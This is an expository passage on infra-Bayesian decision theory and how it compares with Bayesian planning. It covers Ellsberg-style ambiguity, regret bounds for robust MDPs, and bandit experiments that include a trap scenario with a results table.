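Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, including aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs. Something like a sunk cost can matter in the example with two reward rules. If REVERSE HEADS paid 1 after tails instead of 0.5, the best plan after heads would be to say "heads" with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. An agent that follows the best plan therefore acts differently after heads because of a reward it can no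 longer receive.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot, in general, both keep to its plans and ignore what would have happened after other observations. If it knows it will later depart from its plan, it may have good reason to avoid information, just as a dieter may have good reason to keep no biscuits in the house.

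The dispute matters little for many engineering uses, because the designers compute a policy once and the machine follows it without replanning. The problem does arise when a system recomputes its policy after each observation, as many planners do to save computation.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as a max-min theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. They argue that this is the normal situation because an agent cannot hold a complete description of a world that contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

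Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of a Bayesian agent in that situation. The agent believes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with a uniform prior over that bias. In fact the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run. It takes longer to correct itself as the runs get longer, and its predictions never converge. If heads and tails alternated, its prediction would converge to 1/2, which is wrong about every flip but still a reasonable summary of the sequence.

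An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For instance, the hypothesis "every second flip is heads" corresponds to the set of all distributions in which that is true, and the agent plans for the worst of them.

Another of Gelb's examples involves an opponent, Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers to two yes-or-no questions and how the agent will answer them. Each correct answer is "yes" with probability 1/2. Omega asks one of the questions, and the agent wins 1.1 if it answers correctly and loses 1 if it does not. A Bayesian agent that assumes its answers cannot affect which question Omega asks expects to gain 0.05, so it accepts the bet. But it would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that it gets wrong, so it loses 0.475 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set includes every way in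 which Omega might choose refuses the bet. The example depends on Omega predicting the agent's answers. If the agent could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, it would gain 0.05 on average, and a max-min agent would do so.

The theory solves the problem of abandoned plans by storing more than a probability distribution for each model. In the finite version used by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each model has a distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b, and it values a return f at

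λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The agent maximises the lowest such value over its models. When it makes an observation, it updates each model in two steps:

1. It keeps only the part of μ that agrees with the observation, without scaling it back up to 1. A model that considered the observation unlikely therefore has less influence on later decisions.
2. It adds to b the return that the model expected from everything that did not happen.

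A final rescaling, the same for all models, plays the role of normalisation in Bayes' rule. In the example with two reward rules, the offset after heads is each rule's contribution from tails, 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" with probability x is then worth 0.5 + 0.5x under COPY and 0.25 + 0.5(1 − x) under REVERSE HEADS. The lower of these values is highest at x = 1/4, so the agent keeps to its plan without adding false models. However, its decision now depends on rewards from a branch that did not occur, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein would object to.

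The rule reduces to Bayes' rule when there is only one model. An agent can also handle both kinds of uncertainty together, averaging over models where it has a prior and taking the worst case where it has none.

*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* applies the theory to MDPs and POMDPs with sets of transition probabilities. These are essentially robust MDPs and POMDPs in which nature may choose new probabilities from the sets at every step. A planner can obtain such a model by merging states of a larger one. Suppose a machine's monthly breakdown risk is 1 percent with new bearings and 2 percent with worn ones, and the planner does not want to model the bearings. Merging the two conditions gives a single working state with a risk between 1 and 2 percent. Running the machine is still worth at least 33.6, however the bearings wear. A Bayesian who assumed one fixed risk would have ruled out the true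 process, in which the risk changes as the bearings wear.

#### Learning which guarantees hold

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied how fast an agent can learn such partial models. Each of several actions has a fixed set of outcome distributions, which the agent does not know. In each round the agent picks an action, and an adversary picks a distribution from that action's set. Regret here means the shortfall from the max-min reward the agent could have guaranteed had it known the sets. This benchmark is lower than the one used in minimax regret.

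Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They explain that the best action in hindsight is an unworkable benchmark, because for some robust MDPs regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length. Since their models are sets, several can be true at once, such as "the risk is below 5 percent" and "the risk is between 1 and 2 percent". An agent with low regret against all the true models earns, on average, about as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

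The learning rule works like a prediction market. Each model is a bettor whose wealth serves as a posterior weight, and the agent's forecast sets the market's odds. The algorithm chooses the forecast so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens. The forecast therefore cannot keep contradicting a true model, because that model's bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth. Another bettor profits whenever the forecast is too optimistic about rewards. The agent then picks actions that either have low regret according to the forecast or reveal which models are wrong.

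For Kosoy's bandits with linear structure, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the model class, where the 2024 bound grew with its square. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the total regret over T episodes is at most of the order of

H · √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms, if the rewards in an episode add up to about 1. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows as T^(2/3). To reduce the average regret per episode to a tenth, the new bound requires 100 times as many episodes, and the old one 1,000 times as many. But the new bound depends more strongly on the number of states. With rewards on the same scale and constants ignored, it is the smaller of the two only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, whereas that of Tian and colleagues is. Whether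 an efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T is an open question.

These results assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, for instance because each episode starts afresh. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a pair of environments in which this assumption fails. In the first environment, the agent has two possible first moves, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell forever. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret in both environments, and neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do there.

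### Tests on the same tasks

Few experiments compare the two approaches directly, and some of the best-known work combines them. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues used a posterior to adjust the uncertainty set as data came in. Their agent was less conservative than robust methods with a fixed set and adapted faster to changed dynamics. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes maximised the average of the worst returns under a prior. They framed this as a game in which an adversary can distort the prior's predictions by a limited amount. If the objective is the average of the worst 10 percent of returns, for example, the adversary can make a sequence of events at most ten times as likely.

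Aryal and colleagues directly compared max-min and Bayesian planning on small problems with one state. They first gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single model and confirmed that it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four standard bandits.

Aryal and colleagues then tested two arms that paid 1 with probabilities that could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. This choice falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for always choosing arm 1. The Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on a single corner of the range, some of which favour arm 1. As the researchers acknowledge, a uniform prior would also have led to arm 2, so the test shows the effect of a badly chosen prior, not a general weakness of Bayesian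 planning.

The main experiment added a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that rewards more often also has a small chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm rewards more often but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the arm that looked best. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knows the true world.

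| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds and much better in mostly safe ones. With the wrong prior it did far worse, and switching to posterior sampling barely helped (595.2). In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time, losing 0.4 per round. It never gathered the evidence that could have shown the world was safe, so its regret would keep growing in a longer run.

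The regret figures imply that each run had 100 rounds and that the trap had a 1 percent chance of triggering on each pull. Pulling the higher-reward arm therefore gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm that is should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 4 percent. The experiment's wrong prior, 1 percent, was below this threshold. A less confident Bayesian agent, with a prior of 10 or 50 percent, would have made the same cautious choice as the infra-Bayesian agent and given up the same reward in safe worlds.
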